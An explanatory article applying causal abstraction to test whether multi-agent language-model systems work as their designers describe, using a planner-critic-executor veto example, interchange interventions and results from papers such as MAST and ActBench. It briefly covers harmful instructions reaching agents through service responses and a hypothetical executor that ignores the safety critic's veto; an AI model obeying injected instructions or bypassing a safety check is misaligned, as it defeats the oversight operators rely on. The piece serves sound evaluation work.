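# Causal abstraction as a test of what multi-agent AI systems compute

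## Why logs and scores cannot confirm a description of an agent system

A multi-agent language-model system is a program that makes several calls to a language model, each with its own instructions, and passes text between them to work on one task. Builders usually explain such a system in a sentence or two, for example "the planner proposes, the critic vetoes, the executor acts." Causal abstraction is a theory of when a short description like this is true of a complicated system. Roughly, the description is true if changes to the running system always have the effects that the description predicts. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out the theory in detail, and researchers have used it for several years to study the inside of single neural networks, but applying it to groups of language-model agents is new.

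Each agent in such a system starts from a role prompt, which gives instructions such as "You are a critic; reject any plan that could destroy data." The program sends this prompt to a language model along with any other text the agent needs, and the reply becomes a message that other agents may receive. Some replies request a tool, such as a web search or a database command, which the program runs before returning the result. Ordinary connecting code determines the order of the calls and which text goes into each prompt. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) define an agent similarly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by its prompt, its conversation so far and its ability to act on an environment. A planner and a critic can be the same network with the same weights, differing only in the text they receive.

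The *designer's description* is a builder's short account of what each part does and how the parts affect the result. Some of it covers jobs, such as the critic reading plans and rejecting the unsafe ones. The rest covers influence, which a role prompt cannot guarantee. For example, saying that the critic "vetoes" plans means that its verdict stops the executor. Sometimes the connecting code enforces this by refusing to start the executor after a veto, and anyone with access to the code can check. Often, though, the verdict is only added to the executor's prompt as another paragraph. The executor's instructions may tell it to respect vetoes, but whether it does depends on what the network computes from the whole prompt, which nobody can determine by reading the code.

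### The description as a causal model

A *causal model* makes a claim about influence precise, using a set of variables and a rule for each that determines its value from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model also predicts the effects of interventions. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the variable's own rule. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of networks, uses the same definition. Observing a variable can help predict an event even when intervening on that variable would not change the event. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain.

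Take a system with a planner, a critic and an executor that runs commands on a company's servers. Its designer says that the critic vetoes unsafe plans and that the executor acts only if there is no veto. Three variables are enough to write this down:

- *Plan risk* is "safe" or "unsafe". It is the input, and it depends on what the planner proposes.
- *Verdict* is "veto" if plan risk is "unsafe", and "pass" otherwise.
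- *Action* is "act" if verdict is "pass", and "hold" otherwise.

This is the *high-level model*, which expresses the designer's description as a causal model with few variables. Plan risk affects the verdict, and the verdict affects the action. The rule for action depends only on the verdict, so there is no direct link from plan risk to action. That absence matters as much as the two links, because it means that in this model the danger in a plan affects the executor only through the critic.

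The *low-level model* describes the running system in the same form, with variables for the prompts, messages, tool results and code and, where needed, for the activations, the numbers a network computes to produce its reply. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents an agent's run as roughly such a causal model. Each step has a state (the instructions, the available tools and all messages so far), an action that the language model samples given that state, and a result that the environment returns. The outcome is scored at the end. A real run can have hundreds of these variables, and the word "veto" in the high-level model may stand for a page of the critic's prose. The designer claims that the three-variable model is nevertheless true of the larger one.

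### Three systems with the same logs

The running system might work in any of the following three ways. The planner and the critic are identical in all three, and the critic makes no mistakes.

- In **system A** the executor obeys the critic. It acts exactly when the verdict is "pass".
- In **system B** the executor ignores the critic and screens plans itself. It acts exactly when its own screening finds the plan safe.
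- In **system C** the executor acts only if both the critic and its own screening pass the plan.

Suppose that the executor's screening, where it has one, is as good as the critic's. Every run that nobody has tampered with then falls into one of two rows:

| Plan risk | Critic's verdict | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | pass | acts | acts | acts |
| unsafe | veto | holds | holds | holds |

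Only system A works as the designer says, but even a million transcripts from system B would look the same as those from system A. In both, the critic writes its verdicts, the executor receives them, and the executor's action agrees with them every time. The executor might even write, "The critic has approved this plan, so I will proceed." A language model can produce that sentence in any of the three systems, whatever led to the action.

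Task accuracy does not distinguish the three systems either. If the right behaviour is to act on safe plans and hold back on unsafe ones, all three score 100 per cent, and they would do the same on more test cases of this sort. The Stanford AI Lab describes the same problem in a single network. A network may add three numbers without error, but its accuracy does not show whether it adds the first two and then the third or does something else. It can get every answer right and still respond to changes in its internal states in ways that a proposed model of its computation does not predict. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) similarly reports that overall performance did not reveal how communication worked between agents that exchange internal network states instead of words.

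The difference between the systems matters when a component changes. Suppose the company replaces the critic with a cheaper model that lets some unsafe plans through. System A will carry them out, but systems B and C still won't. If the new critic is too strict, systems A and C will stall on harmless plans, while system B will carry on as before. A builder who believes the description but has built system B may spend months improving a critic that has no effect.

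Real critics make mistakes, but logs of those mistakes may not show whether the executor obeys the critic. If the critic vetoes a harmless plan and the executor holds back, the executor may be obeying the veto, or its own screening may have made the same mistake. For example, the phrase "delete all temporary files" in the plan could mislead both. Such shared errors are quite likely if both agents run on the same network. A log in which the executor acts despite a veto is more informative, because it directly contradicts the designer's rule. Logs can therefore refute a description if such a case happens to occur, but a long record of agreement is much weaker evidence for it, because systems B and C produce agreement too.

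This is a case of a well-known problem in statistics. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) starts from the fact that many causal structures can produce the same joint probability distribution, that is, the same frequencies for every combination of values. Even with two variables, passive observation cannot show whether one causes the other or a hidden common cause drives both. In system A the verdict causes the action, while in system B the plan's risk causes both the verdict and the action. Here the common cause is observed, so the usual remedy would be to hold it constant and check whether the action still varies with the verdict. That fails because the critic reliably vetoes every unsafe plan, so the verdict never varies among unsafe plans.

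*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about seeing, doing and imagining. It proves that for almost all causal models, the answers to questions about seeing leave some questions about doing open. Whether the executor holds back when there is a veto is a question about seeing. The designer's description also answers a question about doing, which is whether the executor would hold back if someone made the verdict a veto.

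### What reading traces does offer

A trace, the detailed log of one run, can still rule out some common explanations of failure, such as a lost message. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes the traces of a system in which a planner hands work to a coder. They record which agent took each step and in which phase, which model it called, and when one agent sent a message and the other received it. An engineer can use such a record to establish that the critic's verdict reached the executor before the executor acted, but not that the executor used the verdict.

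The best-known attempt to learn from traces in bulk is MAST, a failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. They studied seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They derived 14 failure modes from a close reading of 150 traces and grouped them into three categories: faults in the system's specification and design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. The modes include step repetition and loss of the conversation history. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model used as an automatic annotator agreed with the human labels at 0.77, and the resulting dataset has 1,642 labelled traces.

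The taxonomy is useful because it gives builders common terms for the failures of agent teams and a count of how often each occurs, where before they had mostly anecdotes. However, the list depends on the kind of system the annotators studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy for agents that keep their information private, finds that step repetition and loss of history do not arise in the same way when each agent holds its own context.

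But a taxonomy of observed failures does not test a causal claim. One of the 14 failure modes is an agent ignoring another agent's input, which is what distinguishes system B from system A. An annotator can apply that label only where the transcript shows an agent going against the input it received. System B's executor ignores the critic on every run, but its actions always match the critic's verdicts, so it would never get the label. A taxonomy of failures does not cover a system that succeeds for a reason other than the one its designer gives. Cemri and colleagues themselves warn that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes.

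Even when a run does fail, labeling the failure does not establish its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody who labels a finished transcript can distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They quote a remark from the MAST study that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs." In that study, Cemri and colleagues also tested changes to the design of whole systems, with gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent. These interventions are evidence about the redesigns, but the labels on individual traces are still interpretations made after the run.

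Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how a tally of labels can mislead. In ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for safety research, harmful instructions reached the agent through responses from outside services in 84.9 per cent of the 9,199 runs where the attack succeeded. This percentage may reflect the benchmark's design rather than any tendency of agents to trust services too much, because the benchmark delivered the instructions through service responses in 225 of the 266 task pairs they could classify, or 84.6 per cent. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio between services and local files was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 would mean no difference.

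Traces are also hard to read accurately. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, a judge must name the agent and the step responsible for the failure. Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14 per cent for naming the step; *DoVer* (2025) gives a figure below 10 per cent for the leading models of the time. *DoVer* found that better prompts raised the accuracy noticeably, but also that the human reference labels were uncertain in 14 of the cases it re-examined. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that language models acting as judges could disagree about why a run failed even when given identical inputs. Better judges would make taxonomies more reliable, but they could not distinguish systems A, B and C, whose traces do not differ.

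*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most methods for assigning responsibility infer it from recorded runs, while relatively few change a suspected factor and run the system again. The review notes that association alone does not show whether changing that factor would have altered the outcome. Evaluations of agents' roles face the same difficulty. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that weighed its colleagues' arguments may reach the same decision as one that only counted their votes.

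A test of the designer's description therefore has to change the verdict, keep the plan fixed, and check whether the action changes with the verdict. If a tester gives the executor an unsafe plan and replaces the critic's veto with a "pass", the executor acts in system A but not in systems B and C. If the plan is safe and the tester replaces the "pass" with a veto, the executor acts only in system B. Both alterations are needed to tell the three systems apart, because system C behaves like system B under the false "pass" and like system A under the false veto. Each alteration creates a combination of plan and verdict that the unaltered system never produces. The tester can copy the replacement verdict from another run in which the critic issued it, a substitution the theory calls an interchange intervention.

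## When a description counts as true of a system

Replacing one verdict tests only one prediction of the designer's description, which implies a result for every setting of its variables. The theory of causal abstraction defines what must hold across all of these settings for the description to count as true. The theory centers on one equation, which researchers have tightened several times because descriptions that nobody would want to call true could satisfy the early versions.

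The equation uses two translations from the running system to the description. The first, written τ (tau), translates states. It takes the complete record of a run, with every prompt, message and tool result, and returns a value for each high-level variable, for example "unsafe, veto, hold". The second, written ω (omega), translates interventions. It takes a change that a tester can make to the running system, such as putting a particular page of text in place of the critic's message, and returns the matching change to the description, such as setting verdict to "veto". Let L be the low-level model, H the high-level model, and L[i] the complete state that the running system reaches after intervention i. The condition is then:

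τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)], for every intervention i that ω translates.

The equation requires two procedures to give the same result. In the first, a tester makes a change in the running system, lets the system finish and translates the outcome into the description's terms. In the second, the tester translates the change, makes it in the description and works out the consequences from the description's rules. Suppose the change is to insert a veto into a run with a safe plan. The description's result is "safe, veto, hold". System A, whose executor obeys the critic, ends in a state that translates to the same result. System B, whose executor ignores the critic, ends in a state that translates to "safe, veto, act", so the equation fails. Changing nothing normally counts as an intervention too, so ordinary runs must also agree with the description.

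### Descriptions that fit too easily

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) and called a pair of models that meets it an *exact transformation*. Because their models include chance, the translated outcomes must be as probable after the low-level intervention as they are in the high-level model after the translated intervention. This suits language-model agents, which sample their replies and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to map at least one low-level intervention to each intervention that the high-level model allows. If one low-level intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation in the same way.

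An exact transformation rules out any description that gets the effect of an allowed intervention wrong. However, the modeller chooses the allowed interventions, the probability of each input, and τ and ω. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, used examples to show how much these choices can hide, and proposed a sequence of stricter definitions.

Their most extreme example links two unrelated models. Each model always receives one fixed input, the only allowed intervention is to change nothing, and τ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other is in. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other. The same problem would arise in a test with one task, no interventions, and a τ that labels every transcript "safe, pass, act".

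Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is the *uniform transformation*, which must hold whatever the probabilities of the low-level inputs. This rules out descriptions that fit only because of how someone chose the test cases. The description "the executor always acts" agrees with every run on a set of harmless plans, but it fails once the inputs can include a dangerous plan. Beckers and Halpern say that the requirement also rules out the example of the unrelated models, but the example as they define it survives, because its τ returns the same state for every run under any probabilities. A later requirement, that τ must be able to reach every high-level state, rules it out.

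A second loophole lies in the choice of ω. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with two variables each. In one model the second variable copies the first, and in the other the two are independent. The modeller allows only interventions on the first variable in the copying model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the independent model. If ω pairs these interventions, the two models count as uniform transformations of one another. In the veto example, this would be like inserting a veto, shutting down the executor at the same moment, and recording both changes as "set verdict to veto". The action would then appear to follow the verdict in any system.

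The remedy is to derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. For each intervention, τ maps every conceivable low-level state compatible with it to a high-level state. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention translates into setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation, and the equation does not apply to it. Inserting a veto leaves everything else open, so it translates into setting the verdict alone. Inserting a veto and shutting down the executor translates into setting both the verdict and the action, so it no longer counts as a test of the link between them.

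A description can also contain more than the system does. Beckers and Halpern add a switch to a correct model, with arbitrary rules for what happens when the switch is off. The switch is always on in the low-level system, so no low-level run tests those rules. A designer would do the same by describing an "emergency mode" in which the planner overrules the critic, when the system has no such mode. Requiring every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state rules this out. When τ meets this requirement and ω is derived, Beckers and Halpern call the relation a *τ-abstraction*.

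Their next definition, *strong abstraction*, no longer lets the modeller leave out inconvenient interventions on the high-level variables. It must be possible to change each variable, alone and in any combination with others. This excludes variables that cannot be changed independently. Suppose we describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can restrict the other. A description of a critic that used "number of objections" and "number of serious objections" would have the same defect.

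The strictest definition in the sequence is *constructive abstraction*. It requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that are left out of the description. Each high-level variable must depend only on its own group. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters respond to two campaign advertisements, and the high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates into setting its total, but setting a single vote has no translation. Beckers and Halpern suspect that strong abstraction already implies constructive abstraction under minor conditions, but did not prove it. They expect the constructive form to be the most common in practice. It is also the natural one for agent systems, because the plan, the critic's message and the executor's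 reply are separate pieces of text.

### A framework for more kinds of intervention

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) generalised these definitions, mainly for research on neural networks. Its framework covers interventions that change the rule that determines a variable, as well as those that fix the variable at a value. For example, a tester can replace the critic's rule by rewriting its prompt, or build a new rule out of the old one by reversing whatever the critic would have said. The framework also singles out sets of operations that behave like ordinary value-setting. In such a set, changes to different variables can come in either order, and a second change to the same variable overrides the first. Reversal does not behave this way, because reversing a verdict twice restores the original. The broader interventions are needed because a network often spreads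 one concept over many neurons that also carry other concepts, so the concepts can be assigned to separate groups of variables only after a change of coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues also let τ be undefined for some states, and if a run ends in such a state after an intervention, the equation counts as false. Suppose an executor receives a veto on a harmless plan and, instead of acting or holding, writes a new plan of its own. The description doesn't include this outcome, so τ is undefined there, and the run counts against the description rather than being discarded as unreadable.

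The framework breaks every constructive abstraction into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Applying them to a low-level model does not always produce a true description. In one of the paper's small examples, a variable Y depends on X, and merging the two values of X leaves a model that can no longer determine Y. The same would happen if "veto" meant both "do not run this" and "do not run this without a backup" while the executor treated the two differently, because no rule could then correctly determine the action from the verdict.

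If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is also an exact transformation of the third. A tester can therefore check a description against the agents' messages and leave the relation between messages and network activations for separate work. But the framework leaves out probability because it was built for deterministic networks. To apply it to agents that sample their replies, a tester has to fix the randomness or compare frequencies, as Rubenstein and colleagues do.

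### The interchange intervention

The equation covers every intervention that has a translation, which is far too many to try when a single value can be a page of text. The interchange intervention provides a set that a tester can actually run. For the critic's verdict it works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, here two plans. One is for the base run and the other for the source run.
2. Run the system on the source plan and record the critic's message.
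3. Run the system on the base plan, but put the recorded message in place of the one the critic would have sent.
4. Let the rest of the system proceed by its own rules, and note the action.
5. Do the same in the high-level model: work out the verdict for the source plan, insert it into the calculation for the base plan, and work out the action.
6. Compare the two actions.

Testing some descriptions requires more than one source run. If a system has a security critic and a budget critic, the tester can take the security verdict from a run on a dangerous plan and the budget verdict from a run on an expensive one, then insert both into a run on a plan that is neither. This tests how the executor combines the two verdicts. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that compares two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The description has one variable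 for whether each pair matches and an output that compares the two variables. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. The network agrees with the description on all 6,561 combinations of base and source for replacing one variable, and on all 531,441 for replacing both, each from its own source.

In a *recursive* interchange intervention, the replacement value comes from a run that the tester has already altered. For example, the critic's message might reach the executor both directly and through a summary written by a summariser. To test only the route through the summary, the tester first swaps the critic's message in one run and records the resulting summary. The tester then inserts this summary into a fresh base run, leaving the critic's direct message unchanged. Any change in the executor's action must have come through the summary. Geiger and colleagues allow any number of these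 rounds, each taking its values from runs altered in the round before.

One reason to use values from real runs, rather than a handwritten veto or random text, is that they come with a meaning. In Geiger and colleagues' construction, the tester states only which low-level parts belong to which variable and how to read the inputs. A recorded value then stands for whatever the description assigns to the same input. The message the critic wrote about an unsafe plan counts as "veto" because the description assigns a veto to unsafe plans, so nobody has to interpret the text. Text the critic never produces has no meaning under this construction, so its effects cannot confirm or refute the description.

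The construction fails if the critic writes exactly the same words about a safe plan and an unsafe one, because those words would have to mean both "pass" and "veto". Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction then does not hold for that choice of parts.

Testing with only real values supports a weaker claim. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the relation that these tests establish *interchange abstraction*, and show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to values that the low-level model produces. They justify the restriction on the grounds that checking the full condition on arbitrary values may not be feasible in practice. A description that passes is therefore established for messages the critic would write, but it could still be wrong about a message forged by an attacker.

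### Swapping the verdict in the three systems

In the veto example, assume again that the critic and the executor's own screening make no mistakes, and that the critic's message is a single word that doesn't identify the plan it read. Each plan is either safe or unsafe, so there are four pairs of base and source plans. In each pair, the executor receives the base plan and the verdict on the source plan. The description makes the action depend only on the verdict, so it predicts "act" whenever the source plan is safe.

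| Base plan | Source plan | Description predicts | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | act | acts | acts | acts |
| safe | unsafe | hold | holds | acts (mismatch) | holds |
| unsafe | safe | act | acts | holds (mismatch) | holds (mismatch) |
| unsafe | unsafe | hold | holds | holds | holds |
| **Matches** | | | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

The two middle rows are the false veto and the false "pass" described earlier. In the other two rows, the swap replaces a verdict with an identical one.

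System B's two matches provide very little evidence. They come from the pairs in which the swap changes nothing, so they only repeat the results of ordinary runs. On the two pairs where base and source differ, system A matches twice, system C once and system B never. Any overall score, such as the share of swaps that match, therefore depends on how many of the swaps change nothing and so cannot fail to match.

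System C's single mismatch occurs when a dangerous plan gets a false "pass", so the plan's risk must also affect the action by a route other than the verdict. If the designer corrects the description by adding a direct link from plan risk to action, with the rule "act only if the plan is safe and the verdict is pass", system C matches in all four pairs. System A then matches in only three, because it acts on a dangerous plan with a false "pass" where the new rule predicts "hold". System B also matches in three, because it acts on a harmless plan despite a false veto. All three systems have identical logs, but the swaps show that each needs its own description.

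### Which variable to change

Now suppose the tester replaces the whole plan instead of the verdict, everywhere the plan is read, so that the critic and the executor both receive the source plan. The description predicts "act" if the source plan is safe and "hold" if it is not. All three systems match the description in 4 of 4 pairs, so this test cannot distinguish them, however many plans the tester tries.

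This is because the swap turns the base run into an ordinary run on the source plan. The verdict and the executor's own view of the plan then change together, so they never disagree. Geiger and colleagues' definition reflects this by excluding input variables from the targets of an interchange intervention. Overwriting the action with the one from the source run is equally uninformative, because the executor has nothing left to decide and every system matches.

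A useful test changes a variable between the input and the output, at a point where the rival accounts disagree, and holds the other routes at their base values. Here they disagree about whether the verdict controls the action, so the tester should change the verdict and leave the executor's copy of the plan alone. The tester can also replace only the executor's copy of the plan and leave the critic's copy and verdict as they were, in which case the description predicts no change in the action. System A again matches this prediction in 4 of 4 pairs, system B in 2 and system C in 3.

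This matters in practice because swapping the whole plan is the easier experiment. If a team replaces its planner's output, or runs its agents on new tasks, and the new plan reaches every agent that reads plans, the result is only more evidence about overall behaviour. Systems A, B and C share that behaviour, so the result can't distinguish them, even though the team has in a sense intervened on the system.

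### When each component follows its own rule

So far the comparison has used only the final action, although the equation covers the whole state, including the verdict. Comparing only actions misses errors that cancel out. Suppose that in system D the critic writes "veto" for safe plans and "pass" for unsafe ones, while the executor acts on "veto" and holds on "pass". Swapping messages produces the predicted action in all four pairs. Yet if the words have their usual meanings, both agents break their rules. If a company replaced this critic with one that used the words properly, the system would carry out unsafe plans and block safe ones. To catch the errors, the tester has to fix the meanings of the words in advance. Under Geiger and colleagues' construction, the critic's "veto" on a safe plan would count as a "pass", and system D would look correct throughout.

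Lorenz and Tull define a stricter relation, *component-level abstraction*, that looks at each rule separately. For every rule in the high-level model, there must be a piece of the low-level model that does the same job. The piece takes in the low-level parts that stand for the rule's inputs and produces the part that stands for its output. For any low-level input x, it must satisfy:

τ(piece(x)) = rule(τ(x)).

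Running the piece and translating its output gives the same value as translating the input and applying the rule. For any plan given to the critic, the verdict read from its message must match the one the description assigns to a plan of that risk. The pieces must also fit together into the low-level system's own wiring, including when a tester sets some of the variables from outside. Lorenz and Tull call a constructive abstraction with this property a *mechanism-level* abstraction.

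The main advantage is that if every piece matches its rule, so does anything assembled from those pieces. Lorenz and Tull prove that this kind of abstraction can be defined by matching pieces and correct wiring, without mentioning interventions. For an agent system, this suggests that a team could test the critic on plans and the executor on verdicts separately, then infer how the whole system would respond to any swap. A failed check would also identify the agent at fault, which a wrong final action does not.

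Much of this already follows from constructive abstraction, provided the tester compares every variable and not just the output. Lorenz and Tull point out that fixing the low-level parts that represent a variable's direct causes forces the variable to take the value its rule gives, whatever the remaining inputs are. The component-level definition also requires the piece to be separable, with no other influences on it.

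System A shows how demanding this requirement is. Suppose its executor obeys every verdict but quotes the plan in its reply. The quotation does not affect whether the executor acts, so the description is still a constructive abstraction. But the reply now depends on both the plan and the critic's message, so no part of the system produces it from the message alone. Lorenz and Tull give an abstract example of this kind and derive the general condition for deterministic models, which is that every path from one variable's group of low-level parts to another's must pass through the parts that stand for the second variable's direct causes.

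Probabilistic models have to meet a stricter condition. Suppose two critics read the same summary of the plan, and the description omits this summary. Because the summary is sampled, its wording varies, and a bad summary can mislead both critics at once. But a description with a separate rule for each critic treats their errors as independent. Lorenz and Tull's condition rules out hidden shared steps like this one. In their version of the example, counting the shared step as part of the variable that feeds into it solves the problem.

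Most executors have to read the plan to carry it out, so a description of the executor's reply will often fail the component-level test. A designer can avoid this by using a short function, written in ordinary code, that reads only the verdict and starts the executor only after a "pass". If the description's "action" refers to that function's decision, the verdict is its only input and the piece is separable. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether the useful abstractions found in practice generally meet their condition. Their results are proofs about models, and they did not test them on systems of language-model agents.

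## Matching the words of a description to parts of the system

Before testers can swap a verdict, they have to decide which part of the running system counts as the verdict. The earlier examples avoided this problem because their critic replied with a single word. A real critic's reply might begin with the line "Verdict: veto" and continue with three paragraphs on how the plan would delete customer records. The connecting code might read the first line, paste the whole reply into the executor's prompt and save a copy to a file of shared notes. The first line, the pasted reply or the saved copy could each count as the verdict, and the choice affects what a swap can show.

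An *alignment* records that choice. Geiger and colleagues define it as the separate groups of low-level parts that constructive abstraction requires, plus a *value map* for each variable, which turns the content of its group into one of the variable's values. Together the value maps make up the translation τ. The leftover group contains the *unmapped parts*, which the description claims have no influence of their own on what it describes. For the veto description, a tester might write:

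| Variable | Part of the running system | Value map |
|---|---|---|
| Plan risk | the planner's message | "unsafe" if the plan could destroy data, otherwise "safe" |
| Verdict | the critic's reply | "veto" or "pass", according to what the reply means |
| Action | the executor's commands | "act" if it runs any step of the plan, otherwise "hold" |
| (unmapped) | shared notes, logs and everything else | none |

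### Where the verdict might be

The easiest part to match is a typed field in the critic's reply that can hold only "veto" or "pass". It needs almost no value map, and a tester can change it without changing anything else. If ordinary code reads the field and decides whether to start the executor, swapping the field's value tests the whole path from verdict to action. But if the executor is a language model that reads the entire reply, the swap makes the reply contradict itself, with "pass" on the first line followed by three paragraphs about the danger to customer records. If the executor then holds back, it may be ignoring the critic or following the critic's reasons instead of the field.

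Many critics have no such field and give the verdict in a sentence, such as "I would not run this as written." Replacing that sentence tests how much it matters when the argument around it stays the same. The replacement carries the same risk of contradicting the surrounding text, and someone also has to find the sentence. Some critics never state a verdict in one place and only imply it through the conditions and problems they list.

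Inserting the critic's whole reply avoids contradictions because the critic wrote it as one piece, but the reply contains more than a verdict. If a tester inserts a reply about customer records into a run about renaming a folder, the executor may ignore it as misplaced, or it may conclude that customer records are at risk. Either way, the action depends on something other than the verdict. Editing out the details about the other plan produces text that the critic never wrote. A useful control is to insert a reply with the *same* verdict about a different plan. The description predicts that the action won't change, so if it does, something else in the reply matters.

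A tester with access to the network can also look for the verdict in the critic's activations. Changing those activations can show which internal state leads the critic to write "veto", which swapping text cannot do. When agents communicate only in words, the critic's activations affect the executor only through the critic's reply, so the tester has to let the critic write a new reply after the change. Researchers usually have to learn which combination of activations carries a concept, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the usual score for such an alignment checks only the final output, not the description's other variables.

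In some systems the critic writes its verdict to a shared memory that other agents read when they need it. A single swap of that entry tests every agent that reads it afterward, but an agent that read it earlier still has the old verdict in its prompt. The critic may also overwrite the entry later, so the variable is the entry's content at a particular step.

A group can include several of these parts. If the system keeps the verdict in a field, a prompt and a notes file, the safest test replaces all three with their counterparts from the same source run. If the action changes to match that run's verdict, the tester can then replace the parts one at a time to find which one the executor uses. The description makes no prediction for these partial swaps, because a system with "veto" in one place and "pass" in another has no single verdict.

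### Deciding which texts are vetoes

A critic can word a veto in many ways, so the value map has to sort texts into labels. The simplest tool is a parser, code that looks for a fixed phrase such as "Verdict: veto". It is exact but cannot read a reply in any other format. Under Geiger and colleagues' definitions, inserting a reply that the parser can't read doesn't count as a test, because the insertion has no translation into the description. A strict parser therefore limits the test to replies in the expected format, which may be the easiest for executors to obey. The alternatives are a classifier trained on human-labeled examples or a language model acting as a judge.

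Geiger and colleagues' construction labels a reply by its source plan, so it needs no judge, but it works poorly when the critic makes mistakes. Suppose the critic wrongly passes an unsafe plan, and a tester inserts that reply into another run. The construction labels the reply "veto" because the source plan was unsafe, but the executor follows the actual text and acts, so the test records a mismatch. If the tester labels the reply by reading it, the executor's action matches the label, and the critic's mistake correctly appears in the comparison between plan risk and verdict.

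But judges make mistakes too. Suppose a judge mislabels one reply in ten at random. System A, whose executor obeys the critic, then matches the description in only 90 per cent of swaps instead of all of them. System B, whose executor ignores the critic, matches in 10 per cent of the swaps that change the verdict instead of none. If *m* is the true share of matches and *e* the judge's error rate, the tester will observe:

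observed share = *m*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*e*.

If a model also judges whether the executor acted, and it independently errs one time in ten, the two mistakes cancel when both occur. The combined error rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and system A scores 82 per cent. A tester who has measured the error rate on hand-labelled replies can solve the equation for *m* and recover the true figure of 100 per cent.

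This correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the executor's behaviour, which is doubtful if both run on the same network. Suppose the critic writes "I can't fault the deletion step" and the judge and the executor both misread it as an objection. The judge records a veto, the executor holds back, and the test counts this as a match. A careful human reader would have recorded a "pass" that the executor disobeyed. The judge also should not see what happened after the reply, because a judge who knows that the executor held back may read an ambiguous reply as a veto.

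### A worked method: abstract counterfactuals

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for working with labels of this kind. They studied single language models and asked what an agent would have done in a different situation, given what it did in this one. Earlier methods worked with tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one by one. Those methods always make the observed tokens more likely in the new situation, even if the tokens mean something else there.

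Their example is an adventure game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. A token-level method predicts that the agent has become more likely to pick option 2, although its earlier choice was a cautious one. Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of the action, here "cautious" or "courageous", and reason about Y instead. Applied to a critic that has vetoed one plan and now reads another, their method has three steps:

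1. Work out what the observed label implies about the chance factors behind it. A veto makes the factors that favour vetoes more probable.
2. Carry these updated probabilities over to the new plan and calculate how probable each label is there.
3. Turn the labels back into text by weighting each reply the critic might write about the new plan by how likely it is to have each label.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

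P(text | label, context) = P(label | text, context) × P(text | context) / P(label | context).

Suppose the critic would write one of two replies to the new plan. With probability 0.6 it writes "Fine, but archive the files first", which the judge gives a 0.1 chance of being a veto. With probability 0.4 it writes "This needs a backup before anyone runs it", which the judge gives a 0.9 chance of being a veto. The probability of a veto is then 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. Given that the label is "veto", the probability that the critic wrote the backup reply is 0.36/0.42, or about 86 per cent, and the probability that it wrote the archive reply is about 14 per cent.

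This step gives someone testing an agent team another way to insert a veto. The tester can ask the critic about the base plan many times and use a reply that the judge labels "veto", instead of copying a reply about another plan. The reply then fits the run, and the tester only needs to sample from the model. The method fails if the critic never vetoes the base plan, because the rule then divides by zero. A very reliable critic will never veto a harmless plan, so the tester then has to take the veto from another run.

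Pona and colleagues obtained their labels in three ways. For text adventures, they used existing annotations, such as whether an action causes physical harm. For short biographies and Reddit-style comments, they trained classifiers to recognise professions and emotions, which reached F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.63, where 1 means no errors. They also had a language model propose categories for a set of texts and then sort each text into one of them.

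The biography experiment altered the internal states of GPT-2-XL to shift its writing from men's biographies towards women's. Earlier work had found that this can also change the person's profession by accident. Across 250 biographies, the most probable profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with the paper's method and in 40 per cent with the token-level method. The emotion experiment replaced the last token of the prompt, and on the same model the emotion changed in 2 per cent of cases with the paper's method and in 32 per cent with the token-level method. The gap was smaller for categories proposed by a language model, at 27 per cent against 54.

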